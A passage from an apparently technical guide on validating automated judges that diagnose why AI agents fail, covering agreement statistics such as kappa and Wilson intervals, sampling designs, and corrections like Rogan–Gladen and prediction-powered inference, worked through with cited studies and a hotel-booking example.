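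The category of most interest was Compositional Collapse, in which a model explicitly identifies a required part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misapplies it. A similar category, Reasoning Drift, covers transcripts that start correctly until one step introduces an error that carries into later steps. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received the question, the reference answer and the transcript. For each category, it either quoted evidence or wrote "none". A program then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one with evidence. Compositional Collapse was first in that order, and it was the most frequent category for all twelve models.

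The order explains most of that result. Of the 1,546 failures, 775 had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. When Beesetty put Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most frequent category for eleven of the twelve models. Across the six possible orders, Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures. The higher figure counts every failure with any evidence of Collapse, and the lower one counts only failures with no evidence for another category.

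The Lisbon date error also fits two categories, so it would have the same problem. When a failure fits two categories that trigger different repairs, the order of the tests determines which repair the system tries first. A team can choose that order on purpose, or let the diagnoser return both labels.

Beesetty then compared the judge with people. One native speaker of each language read a sample of transcripts, 179 in all, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the name of the category. The reviewers first decided whether the final answer was correct, and they agreed with the judge in 97.8% of cases (kappa 0.932). For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also decided whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

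| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

Kappa follows from these counts:

p_o = (38 + 34) ÷ 142 = 0.507

p_e = (94 ÷ 142) × (52 ÷ 142) + (48 ÷ 142) × (90 ÷ 142) = 0.457

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e) = 0.093

The judge and the reviewers agreed on about half the cases, barely more than chance would give. The judge found Collapse in 66% of the wrong answers and the reviewers in 37%, so comparing the totals would also have suggested a problem. Earlier in the study, when reviewers for only six languages had returned their answers, the judge's rate was 62.1% and the reviewers' was 58.6%. Those totals would not have raised suspicion, even though kappa was only 0.280.

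A kappa of 0.093 could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the judge applied it differently from people. To find out which, a second group of native speakers relabelled the 142 transcripts and marked 21 as unclear. On the remaining 121, the two human reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659, while the judge's kappa with them was 0.074 and 0.094. Leaving out the unclear cases makes the reviewers' agreement look somewhat better. If every unclear answer counts as Collapse, their kappa falls to 0.467, still far above the judge's.

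So people could apply the category, but the judge's labels differed from theirs. Beesetty next gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, the human reviewers' instructions word for word. It marked 15 of the 121 transcripts as unclear. On the other 106, its kappa with the second reviewer was 0.636, compared with 0.147 under the original prompt. The kappa between the model's two sets of labels was only 0.197.

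The two prompts differed in at least four ways. The original definition covered details that the model had "noticed or invented", whereas the reviewers' covered only noticed ones. The original also asked for evidence of every category on every transcript, which may encourage a judge to find some, while the reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question. The reviewers had a worked example, and only the original prompt told the judge to grade against the reference answer. Because Beesetty changed all of these together, nobody knows which mattered.

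The worked example also leaves some doubt about the recovery. It showed a quantity that the model computed and then left out of the last step. Both groups of reviewers were given this example, as was the judge on its second attempt, so all three may have agreed because they adopted the same narrow reading of the category. Even so, a team whose judge disagrees with its annotators should give the judge the annotators' guidelines before paying for a stronger model. It should also treat a validation result as applying only to the model and prompt tested, because editing the prompt can change the labels as much as changing the model would.

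Some of the disagreement also came from errors in the translated problems. In one problem, Ibrahim's dogs each have 13 puppies with spots, and the reference answer of 89% counts all 702 of those puppies as spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations didn't mention the spots, and the translated text supports an answer of 11%. On the 32 sampled transcripts for the two faulty problems in those languages, the judge found Collapse in 27, while the two groups of reviewers found it in 4 and 8. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the problem never mentioned spots.

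Faulty problems do not account for the whole result. Excluding the round of testing that contained them brought the judge's rate (56.5%) and the first reviewers' rate (48.2%) much closer together, but raised kappa only to 0.180.

### Agent errors and task defects

The missing spots are a defect in the task, but the judge reported them as a reasoning failure. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang built AutoTriage to separate task defects from reasoning failures in failed runs of coding agents. A task defect means an ambiguous specification, a broken environment, or a flaky test (one that passes or fails unpredictably). The distinction matters for training as well as debugging, because penalising an agent for failing an impossible task teaches it the wrong lesson.

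AutoTriage's judge is an agent. With full access, it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can execute code, run the tests and analyse the error logs. Hu and colleagues tried three models at three levels of access: the text of the run alone, read-only access, and the full sandbox. GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox performed best of the nine combinations, with a kappa of 0.833. Human annotators on the same software engineering benchmark agreed at 0.929.

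These figures are very high for a judgment about why an agent failed, probably partly because the question has few possible answers and a judge that suspects a test is broken can run it. The Compositional Collapse reviewers had nothing comparable to run.

The 0.833 is still the highest of nine scores, and the top score in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. A team that copies the winning configuration should expect a somewhat lower score on fresh runs. It also can't assume that more access always helps, since the benefit of running code depended on the model.

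Weaker models blamed the task too often and produced plausible defences of the agent. Kappa counts this error the same as wrongly blaming the agent, but the consequences differ. When the judge wrongly blames the task, developers leave a real weakness in the agent unrepaired, and anyone using the judge to filter training data discards a failure the agent could have learned from. When it wrongly blames the agent, developers look for a bug that does not exist. A validation report should therefore give the count of each error alongside kappa.

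### The right step with the wrong explanation

A diagnoser can also agree with people about where a run went wrong and disagree about why. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of agreement separately. Three judges examined customer service and data science runs one step at a time, seeing only what had come before each step. Whenever a judge reported an error, a human annotator who could see the whole run chose one of three labels: the report was right, it had the right location but poor reasoning, or the judge should not have flagged the step.

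The annotators reviewed 1,131 flags. Two of the judges were the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, set to high and low reasoning effort.

| Judge | Flags | Right location | Right location and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 362 (84%) | 250 (58%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 266 (59%) | 157 (35%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 216 (87%) | 148 (60%) |
| All | 1,131 | 844 (75%) | 555 (49%) |

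About a third of the flags in the right location came with a wrong or inadequate explanation. (Pisupati and colleagues report headline figures of about 88% and 65% for their strongest judge, slightly above what their published counts yield for any of the three judges.) In the Lisbon run, a judge might flag step 3 and explain that the planner should have asked about the user's budget. A score based only on location would count this as a success. But if a repair restarted the run from step 3 with advice about the budget, the system would search for rooms in March again.

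More reasoning effort helped GPT-OSS-120B on both measures. It raised about as many flags at high effort as at low effort, but far more of them were right. Qwen3 had the best percentages in the table, but it flagged much less and found only 216 real errors, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort on the same runs.

These percentages measure precision. Annotators reviewed only runs in which at least one judge had flagged an error, and they labelled only the flagged steps. The data omit any error that all three judges missed, so they cannot be used to measure any judge's recall. Estimating how many failures the judges missed requires people to label runs that no judge flagged.

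Anchoring is a risk here too, because the annotators read each judge's explanation before assessing it. Their Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 comes from an initial batch of 15 runs that all three annotators labelled. After that, only one annotator labelled each run. Atla's annotators had to choose error types themselves, and they agreed on them far less.

*SkillTriage* diagnoses failures caused by skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of the tool matched a human audit on the category in 117 of 125 cases and on the exact subcategory in 111. Most of the mismatches were between neighbouring subcategories. For example, when a task implied that a helper function was necessary and the agent did not write one, the tool could report a faulty implementation of nearby code instead of a missing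 element. The paper recommends that such a tool show the part of the skill, the step or the difference in the output that it based its label on. This evidence would make the explanation easier to check, because a reviewer could see that the function was missing whatever label the tool gave.

### When people disagree as much as the detector

The Compositional Collapse category survived because two human reviewers agreed with each other. An audit of simple rules for labelling agent runs had the opposite outcome. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result on about 15% of calls. Because the researchers had corrupted the results themselves, they knew the correct result, the result the calculator returned and which value the agent went on to use.

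One of their rules detected verification, meaning that the agent had checked a result. It counted any calculation the agent sent to the calculator twice. An author reviewed 90 runs and could compare verification labels on 81 of them. The rule and the reviewer agreed on 67, or 82.7%, but kappa was only 0.29.

| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: verified | 4 | 12 | 16 |
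| Rule: not verified | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

Most agents never checked anything, so most of the agreement comes from runs with nothing to find. A rule that never reported verification would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 of the 81 runs, or 93%. The actual rule reported verification in 16 runs and was right in 4, a precision of 0.25. The 12 false reports came from counting every repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. The rule also missed two runs in which the agent explained why a result was wrong but did not recalculate it.

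Adeniji and colleagues then asked two other annotators to label 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any automatic labels. The rule's kappa was 0.28 with one annotator and −0.18 with the other. The two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.29. These values are imprecise with only 40 runs, but the annotators plainly did not agree on what counts as verification, so rewriting the rule alone would not solve the problem.

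An example from the same study shows why the question is hard. The calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6 without calling the calculator again or mentioning the discrepancy. It must have worked out the right value, so one annotator might reasonably call that a check and another might not. The annotators agreed much more often about what was visible in the run. They agreed on all 40 final answers. In a separate set of calculator faults, they agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which value the agent carried forward, but in only 24 of 42 on whether the agent had quietly replaced a wrong value (a kappa of 0.17). A team can often replace a vague category with a question about something observable, such as which value the agent carried forward. For routing, knowing whether a wrong value went into a payment is usually more useful than knowing whether the agent verified it.

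The audit also shows the risk of testing a diagnoser on the runs used to improve it. The first human review exposed gaps in another rule, which traces whether the agent recovered from a wrong value. The researchers revised the rule, and it then matched all 19 of the reviewer's labels on the same runs. The reviewer had chosen those runs by hand and could see the automatic labels. Adeniji and colleagues describe the perfect score as an upper limit. On the random sample, with the automatic labels hidden, the revised rule matched one annotator on 17 of 20 runs (kappa 0.32) and the other on 17 of 18 (kappa 0.64). The annotators agreed with each other on all 20 runs that both could judge.

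### Human agreement as a yardstick

A judge's kappa with human labels is easier to interpret next to the kappa between two people on the same cases. If the judge reaches 0.09 where people reach 0.66 with each other, it is not applying the same category they are. When the judge reaches 0.28 and people reach only 0.29, the category is a more urgent problem than the judge, because people don't apply it consistently either.

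*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for agent failures. Two people and a model, GPT-5.6-sol, labelled 42 failed runs with 17 yes-or-no error codes, such as repeating actions without progress or ignoring the result of a tool call. Each pair of raters can therefore be compared on 714 decisions.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
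| The two people with each other | 86.8% | 0.472 (0.393 to 0.554) |
| The model with each person, averaged | 88.0% | 0.538 (0.470 to 0.602) |

The intervals overlap, so the results do not show that the model agrees with people better than they agree with each other. It does seem to agree with them about as well as another annotator would. The model agreed with one person on 84.5% of the decisions and with the other on 91.5%. It would have looked slightly worse than a human annotator if only the first person had labelled the runs, and much better if only the second had. Researchers who have labels from only one annotator cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

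A diagnoser can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that two categories are equally common and that each of two annotators mislabels 10% of runs, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of runs, so their kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.64. A perfect diagnoser would agree with each of them on 90% of runs, for a kappa of 0.80. A diagnoser that scores 0.64 against one annotator therefore agrees with that annotator as well as the second annotator does, but it could still improve.

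The comparison is also fair only if both figures use the same measure and the same kind of reference. In a second part of their study, Zhou and colleagues had three people and the model classify 60 steps by function, such as planning or verification. The people's average kappa with one another was 0.470. The model's average kappa was 0.644 with the individual people and 0.868 with their majority label. The majority label averages out individual slips, and the 0.868 figure excludes five steps that had no majority. Comparing 0.868 with 0.470 would make the model look almost twice as reliable as people, but the figure comparable to 0.470 is 0.644.

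A less obvious mismatch appears in Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Three annotators labelled each of 200 failed discussions between agents, and a discussion could have several labels. The annotators' agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones. An automatic pipeline scored 0.91 and 0.84 against the final human labels, but on a different measure, F1. The Jaccard index divides the labels two raters share by all the labels that either of them used. F1 divides twice the shared labels by the sum of the two raters' label counts, so it is higher whenever agreement is imperfect. When both come from the same pooled counts,

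Jaccard = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.91 corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.83, and 0.84 corresponds to about 0.72. On a common scale, the pipeline's apparent lead over the annotators nearly disappears. The conversion is only approximate if the annotators' figures are averages over discussions. The pipeline also had an advantage because it was scored against a reference that people had already adjudicated.

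The choice of human labels can also change the verdict. AutoTriage's 0.833 is 90% of the 0.929 that people reached on the software engineering benchmark. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports human agreement above 0.84 for 158 cases across two benchmarks. Dividing by 0.84 would put AutoTriage at 99% of human agreement, but 90% is the better comparison because the 99% figure mixes different sets of tasks.

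Validation also needs a simple baseline, such as the rule that never reported verification. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests such baselines on benchmarks for identifying which step or agent caused a failure. On each benchmark it audits, a predictor that never checks one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1 by exploiting some limitation of the data. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a stronger one might do better. But a team that reports a judge's accuracy should also report the score of a simple predictor, such as one that always picks the agent most often labeled at fault, on the same runs. If the judge scores no higher, its agreement with people is no evidence that it read the run.

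None of these comparisons can detect an error that human annotators share. If the two annotators in the earlier example mislabeled the same 10% of runs, their kappa would be 1. A diagnoser that copied their mistakes would also score 1, while the perfect diagnoser would still score 0.80 and appear worse than a person.

People sometimes blame the agent for a failure that the task caused. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a suite of tests for coding agents that rebuild old software. Its developers found 28 defects in the programs that graded the agents' work, and they had first blamed the model in 27 of those cases. If two of these developers had labelled the failures before finding the defects, they would probably have agreed on most of them and been wrong. A judge that correctly blamed the grading program would have been marked wrong each time. Weaker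 judges in the AutoTriage study tended to blame the task instead, so a team can't assume that human and model errors will cancel out.

More annotators with the same habit would not have found those defects. The developers found some by having models write several separate implementations of the same software. When the implementations agreed but differed from the expected answer, the developers examined the test. Models can share mistakes too, so their agreement is a reason to inspect the grading program but not enough to overturn a human label.

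## Which runs to label and how many

Every agreement figure is an estimate from a limited number of labelled runs, and those labels alone are weak evidence about the runs nobody read. Suppose a diagnoser gives verdicts on 10,000 hotel bookings, and people check 300 of the verdicts and find them all correct. The diagnoser's overall accuracy could still be anywhere from 3%, if all the unchecked verdicts are wrong, to 100%, if they are all right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls such limits identification bounds, and distinguishes them from the much narrower range that random selection can support. If the team drew the 300 bookings at random and the diagnoser's overall accuracy were below about 99%, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding all 300 verdicts correct.

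A random sample can be used to estimate a rate, with a margin of error, for the runs it was drawn from. It can't show whether the diagnoser was right about any particular unlabelled run. It also provides no evidence about runs that couldn't have been selected, such as those that crashed before the harness saved a log.

### Random, stratified and hand-picked samples

In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of selection, so rates in the sample need no adjustment, but most labels go to uneventful runs. If 6% of bookings fail, 300 random bookings contain about 18 failures, which is too few to measure recall well.

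Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, or strata, and draws at random from each. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested automated scanners that look for problems such as broken tools and leaked answers. For each benchmark, they planned to check 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not. The groups can be based on anything known before labelling, even an unreliable score, because the random draw within each group makes the estimate valid. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a risk score to make suspicious items more likely to be drawn, but never treats the score as a label.

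A stratified sample doesn't contain each group in the same proportion as the full set of runs, so each labelled run needs a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number labelled in that group. If the diagnoser flagged 500 of the 10,000 bookings, and people label 100 flagged and 300 unflagged ones, each labelled flagged booking has a weight of 5 and each labelled unflagged booking has a weight of about 31.7.

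| Group | Runs | Labelled | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 5 | 80 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 300 | 31.7 | 6 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 86 | 590 |

The estimated failure rate is 590 ÷ 10,000, or 5.9%. Without weights it would be 86 ÷ 400, or 21.5%, because the team deliberately labelled so many flagged runs.

Stratified sampling can make recall estimates much more precise. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated estimating the recall of a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages and has a true recall of 95%. The estimates had a spread of 3.4 percentage points with random sampling, but only 1.4 points with 60 paragraphs taken from each of ten groups formed by the classifier's predicted probability.

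A hand-picked sample might contain runs from customer complaints, past incidents or a search for a particular failure. A team worried about double payments should collect every case it can find and test the diagnoser on them. But nobody knows how many similar runs the search missed, so the results can't be converted into a rate for ordinary operation. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, uses both random and hand-picked samples. Only 40 of the 1,169 usable messages in its random sample required the model to remember something from earlier. A search of 11,581 further messages found 364 more that did. The benchmark uses the messages found by the search to compare models on memory, and calculates every rate from the random sample.

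Hiding the diagnoser's flags from the annotators prevents anchoring, however the team selects the runs. The human reviewer in *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an audit of an automated pipeline for screening research papers, did not see the AI's labels or reasons. Mohl and colleagues let their reviewers see the scanners' output on the test transcripts, so anchoring may have affected those labels.

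### What ten out of ten shows

The usual margin of error for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), is zero when a diagnoser gets every case right, which would mean that ten correct labels prove perfection. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. For an observed rate p among n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are

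(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

After a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²). Ten out of ten gives 10 ÷ 13.84, or 72%.

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) built an analyzer that sorts failed web agent runs into four categories. They compared its answers with manual labels on 40 runs, ten per category.

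| Failure category | Matches with manual labels | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Got stuck midway | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Stopped at the wrong page | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Made no reasonable attempt | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| Other | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |

The first row matters most, because the analyzer put 42 to 49% of the baseline agents' failures in that category and the researchers designed their new agent to reduce those failures. The check is good evidence that the analyzer recognises agents stuck in loops, but it is consistent with an error rate of more than one in four. If the researchers chose the ten runs by their manual label, as their description suggests, the scores also measure only recall. The precision of a "stuck" verdict depends on how many other failures the analyzer wrongly gives that label. The check also did not test whether the analyzer correctly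 identifies the step where a run went wrong.

A larger check isn't necessarily stronger evidence of agreement with people, because its reference labels may not come from people. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes DARC, a system that chooses a recovery method based on the kind of failure. Its language model diagnosed 72 runs and matched the reference on 70 (97.2%, with a Wilson interval of 90% to 99%). But the reference came from automatic verifiers, with no human labels. The interval therefore describes agreement with the verifiers and doesn't show whether people would accept the verifiers' categories.

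The mix of tasks in that check may also have made it easy. DARC assigns one main failure mode to each of three benchmarks: invalid actions in household tasks, missing procedures in app tasks, and badly formatted answers in finance. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 33%, so the three were equally common among the 72 runs. If the reference labels followed the benchmarks, a model could score 100% just by recognizing the type of task.

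Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) also used models as the reference in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, and they describe their audit as "not human validation". Three language models labelled 150 failed runs without seeing the rule-based labels under test. The rule-based labels matched the models' majority label in 77% of the cases that could be compared.

A diagnoser that catches every real failure in a sample may still miss others. If it misses a share m of all failures, its chance of catching n randomly chosen failures in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3 ÷ n, the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence. A diagnoser that catches all of 30 failures could still miss 10% of failures overall, and ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 failures. Because n counts failures rather than runs, if the 300 random bookings above contain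 18 failures and the diagnoser catches them all, it could still be missing about one in six.

Mohl and colleagues used the same reasoning to decide how many transcripts to read before concluding that fewer than 5% have a given flaw. A reader who never misses the flaw would have to read 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 transcripts and find it in none of them. They assumed that people spot 80% of flaws and scanners 50%, which raises the number to 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 for people and 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 for scanners.

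For rates that aren't close to 0 or 100%, the ordinary margin of error is good enough for planning. If precision is around 80%, labelling 62 flagged runs is enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points. Halving the margin takes about four times as many labels, so estimating it to within about 5 points takes 246.

### Estimating missed failures

Recall is harder to estimate than precision because it also requires labels on unflagged runs, which the Counsel study lacked, and failures are rare among them. In the hotel example, 6 of the 300 labelled unflagged runs had failed, or 2%. Applied to all 9,500, this gives 190 missed failures:

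recall = 400 ÷ (400 + 190) = 0.68

Forgetting the weights would give 80 ÷ 86, or 93%, and make a mediocre diagnoser look excellent.

Even the correct estimate of recall is rough, because it depends on six failures found among 300 labelled unflagged runs. The Wilson interval for that rate is 0.92% to 4.3%, which corresponds to between 87 and 408 missed failures, so recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 82%. This range reflects only the uncertainty in the unflagged sample, but uncertainty about precision adds little. With 80 failures among 100 labelled flags, the interval for precision is 71% to 87%. Varying precision across that range changes estimated recall only from 65% to 70%, so any extra labels should go to unflagged runs.

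If the team labelled 1,200 unflagged runs and again found that 2% had failed, the range would narrow to between 59% and 76%. Labelling them would take 400 to 480 hours at the AgentRx annotators' pace of 20 to 24 minutes per run, compared with 100 to 120 hours for the first 300. Deciding whether a booking failed should be quicker than finding the responsible step, but the work would still take substantial time.

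Grouping the unflagged runs by the diagnoser's score and sampling from each group can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 1,500 unflagged runs scored just below the cut-off and 10% of these failed, while only 0.5% of the other 8,000 did. Labelling 150 runs from each group, or 300 in total, would estimate the number of missed failures about as precisely as labelling 510 unflagged runs at random. However, each labelled run in the lower-scoring group represents about 53 runs, so one failure there can change the estimate substantially. If the team finds 15 failures near the cut-off and none in the lower-scoring group, estimated recall is 73%. One failure in the lower-scoring group would reduce it to 66%.

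Annotators' mistakes matter more in the unflagged sample than elsewhere. If they wrongly marked three successful bookings as failures, only three of the six misses would be real, and recall would be about 81%. If they instead overlooked one failure in five, there would be about 240 misses among all the unflagged runs, and recall would be about 63%. A second person should check every failure found in the unflagged sample and some of the runs that the first person passed.

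### Repeated runs of one task

Teams often run the same task several times because agents behave differently each time. Ten runs of the Lisbon booking all contain the same ambiguous date, and a diagnoser that overlooks it once will probably overlook it again. Treating the runs as ten independent cases makes the margin of error too small.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar runs of the same task are. It is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from inconsistency within a task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to measure how consistent agents are. With R runs of each task, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative is

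effective sample size = total runs ÷ (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each prompt. The median ρ was 0.744, so a model's 495 runs gave about as much information as 124 runs on different problems. For predicting performance on new problems, an interval that treated all 495 runs as independent was about half as wide as it should have been. For measuring performance on only those 99 problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because problem difficulty was no longer a source of uncertainty. These figures measure whether code passed its tests. A diagnoser's errors could be more or less alike across runs, so a team should estimate ρ from its own labels.

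Resampling by task gives an interval that allows for this similarity, without a formula for each measure:

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the number drawn equals the number in the sample. Some tasks will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every labelled run of each task drawn, and repeat a task's runs if the task appears twice.
3. Calculate precision, recall or kappa on the resulting set, with weights if the sample was stratified.
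4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Tasks can themselves come in groups. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested DARC on 168 app tasks, three from each of 56 scenarios, so they resampled scenarios instead of tasks, 20,000 times. Resampling fails when the diagnoser made no mistakes, because every resample is then perfect too. In that case, a cautious team can use the Wilson interval or the 3 ÷ n limit, with n as the number of tasks.

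Asking the judge about the same run repeatedly adds even less, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from language models and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When labels are scarce, one run from each of 50 tasks is usually a better choice than ten runs from each of five.

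### Correcting a failure rate for the diagnoser's errors

Labelling a new sample every month is expensive, so a team may want to estimate the failure rate from the diagnoser's flags alone. The share of flagged runs is a biased estimate because it includes false alarms and omits missed failures. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening in 1978. It corrects the estimated rate but not the flags on individual runs.

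Let π be the true failure rate, s the diagnoser's recall (also called sensitivity), and c its specificity, the share of successful runs that it leaves unflagged. Flags come from failures that the diagnoser catches and from successful runs that it flags by mistake, so the flagged share q is

q = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

π = (q + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

In the hotel example, s is 400 ÷ 590 = 0.678. An estimated 9,410 bookings succeeded and the diagnoser flagged 100 of them, so c is 9,310 ÷ 9,410 = 0.989. If the diagnoser flags 8% of bookings the following month, the estimated failure rate is (0.08 + 0.989 − 1) ÷ (0.678 + 0.989 − 1), or about 10.4%.

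The correction assumes that s and c are the same for the new runs as for the labelled ones, but it allows the failure rate to change, as it often does after release. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by varying the share of correct answers in the labelled set while keeping the test set fixed. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the truth on average, while a method that learns to convert judge scores into expected labels was off by as much as 14 points. But if the agent starts to fail in a new way that the diagnoser rarely catches, s falls and the corrected failure rate will be too low.

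The denominator, s + c − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect diagnoser and 0 for one that flags failed and successful runs equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. Too few labels can also produce impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity estimate for one catalogue of films relied on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

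The interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in s and c as well as in q. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive such an interval for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) instead uses resampling, for a judge that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. Each of 10,000 rounds redraws the papers and the judge's sensitivity (61 of 70 correct) and specificity (91 of 94). None of the labelled pairs had two human reviewers, so applying the correction to such pairs relies on an untested assumption, as the study acknowledges.

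Lee and colleagues also ask when a corrected judge estimates the rate better than the same number of human labels used directly. When half of the cases are positive, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both to do better, even with unlimited judge verdicts. By their formula, the threshold rises to about 95% when the failure rate is 5.9%. The hotel diagnoser's specificity is high enough to make up for its low recall, but its corrected estimate would have only about 8% less variance than a direct human count. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition for doing better than direct labeling, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

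Using the same correction to compare two agents is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the correction, using shared values of s and c, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. A team comparing an old and a new version of its agent should therefore label runs from both and check that s and c are similar.

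### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the flagged share without estimating s or c. People label a random sample of the current runs, and the team adds the average difference between their labels and the diagnoser's:

estimated failure rate = flagged share of the unlabelled runs + (human failure rate − flagged share) in the labelled runs

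Suppose people label 400 random bookings out of 10,000 and find 26 failures, or 6.5%. The diagnoser flagged 22 of the same 400, or 5.5%, and 5% of the other 9,600. The estimated failure rate is 5% + (6.5% − 5.5%) = 6%. This is lower than the 6.5% that people found because the diagnoser flagged a slightly larger share of the labelled sample than of the rest, so the sample probably also had a slightly larger share of failures.

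Precision improves because people and the diagnoser agree on most labels. If both marked 18 of the same bookings as failures, they disagreed on only 12 of the 400, so the difference between their labels varies less than the human labels do. The margin of error falls from about 2.4 percentage points with human labels alone to about 1.8. Reaching that margin without the diagnoser would take roughly 760 human labels.

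With a poor diagnoser, the basic method can be less precise than human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, addresses this with a tuning factor λ:

estimated failure rate = human failure rate + λ × (flagged share of the unlabelled runs − flagged share of the labelled runs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the diagnoser. The best value depends on how closely the diagnoser's labels follow the human ones. In the hotel example, the best value is about 0.77, which gives an estimate of 6.1%.

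Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the basic method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their proof assumes that cases are chosen for human labeling purely at random. If the team labels complaints, or reuses last quarter's labels after the failure rate has changed, the average difference may no longer apply and the estimate can be biased. A stratified sample is fine if the calculation includes the weights. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation also assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people label next. If a team uses the failures it has just found to decide where to look for more, it needs one of the newer versions of the method that allow this.

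The choice between the two corrections depends mainly on which labels are available. PPI++ is usually better with labels from a fresh random sample of the current agent's runs. With only older labels, Rogan–Gladen can correct for a changed failure rate, provided the diagnoser still makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates. Neither correction can make up for a very weak judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 percentage points. The interval of 6 to 24 points did not include the true lead of 4.8.

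## Whether the labelled step caused the failure

To find out whether a step caused the failure, someone has to change the run and see whether the outcome changes. Agreement on the step, however precisely measured, doesn't show that it caused the failure.

### Symptom, mistake and cause

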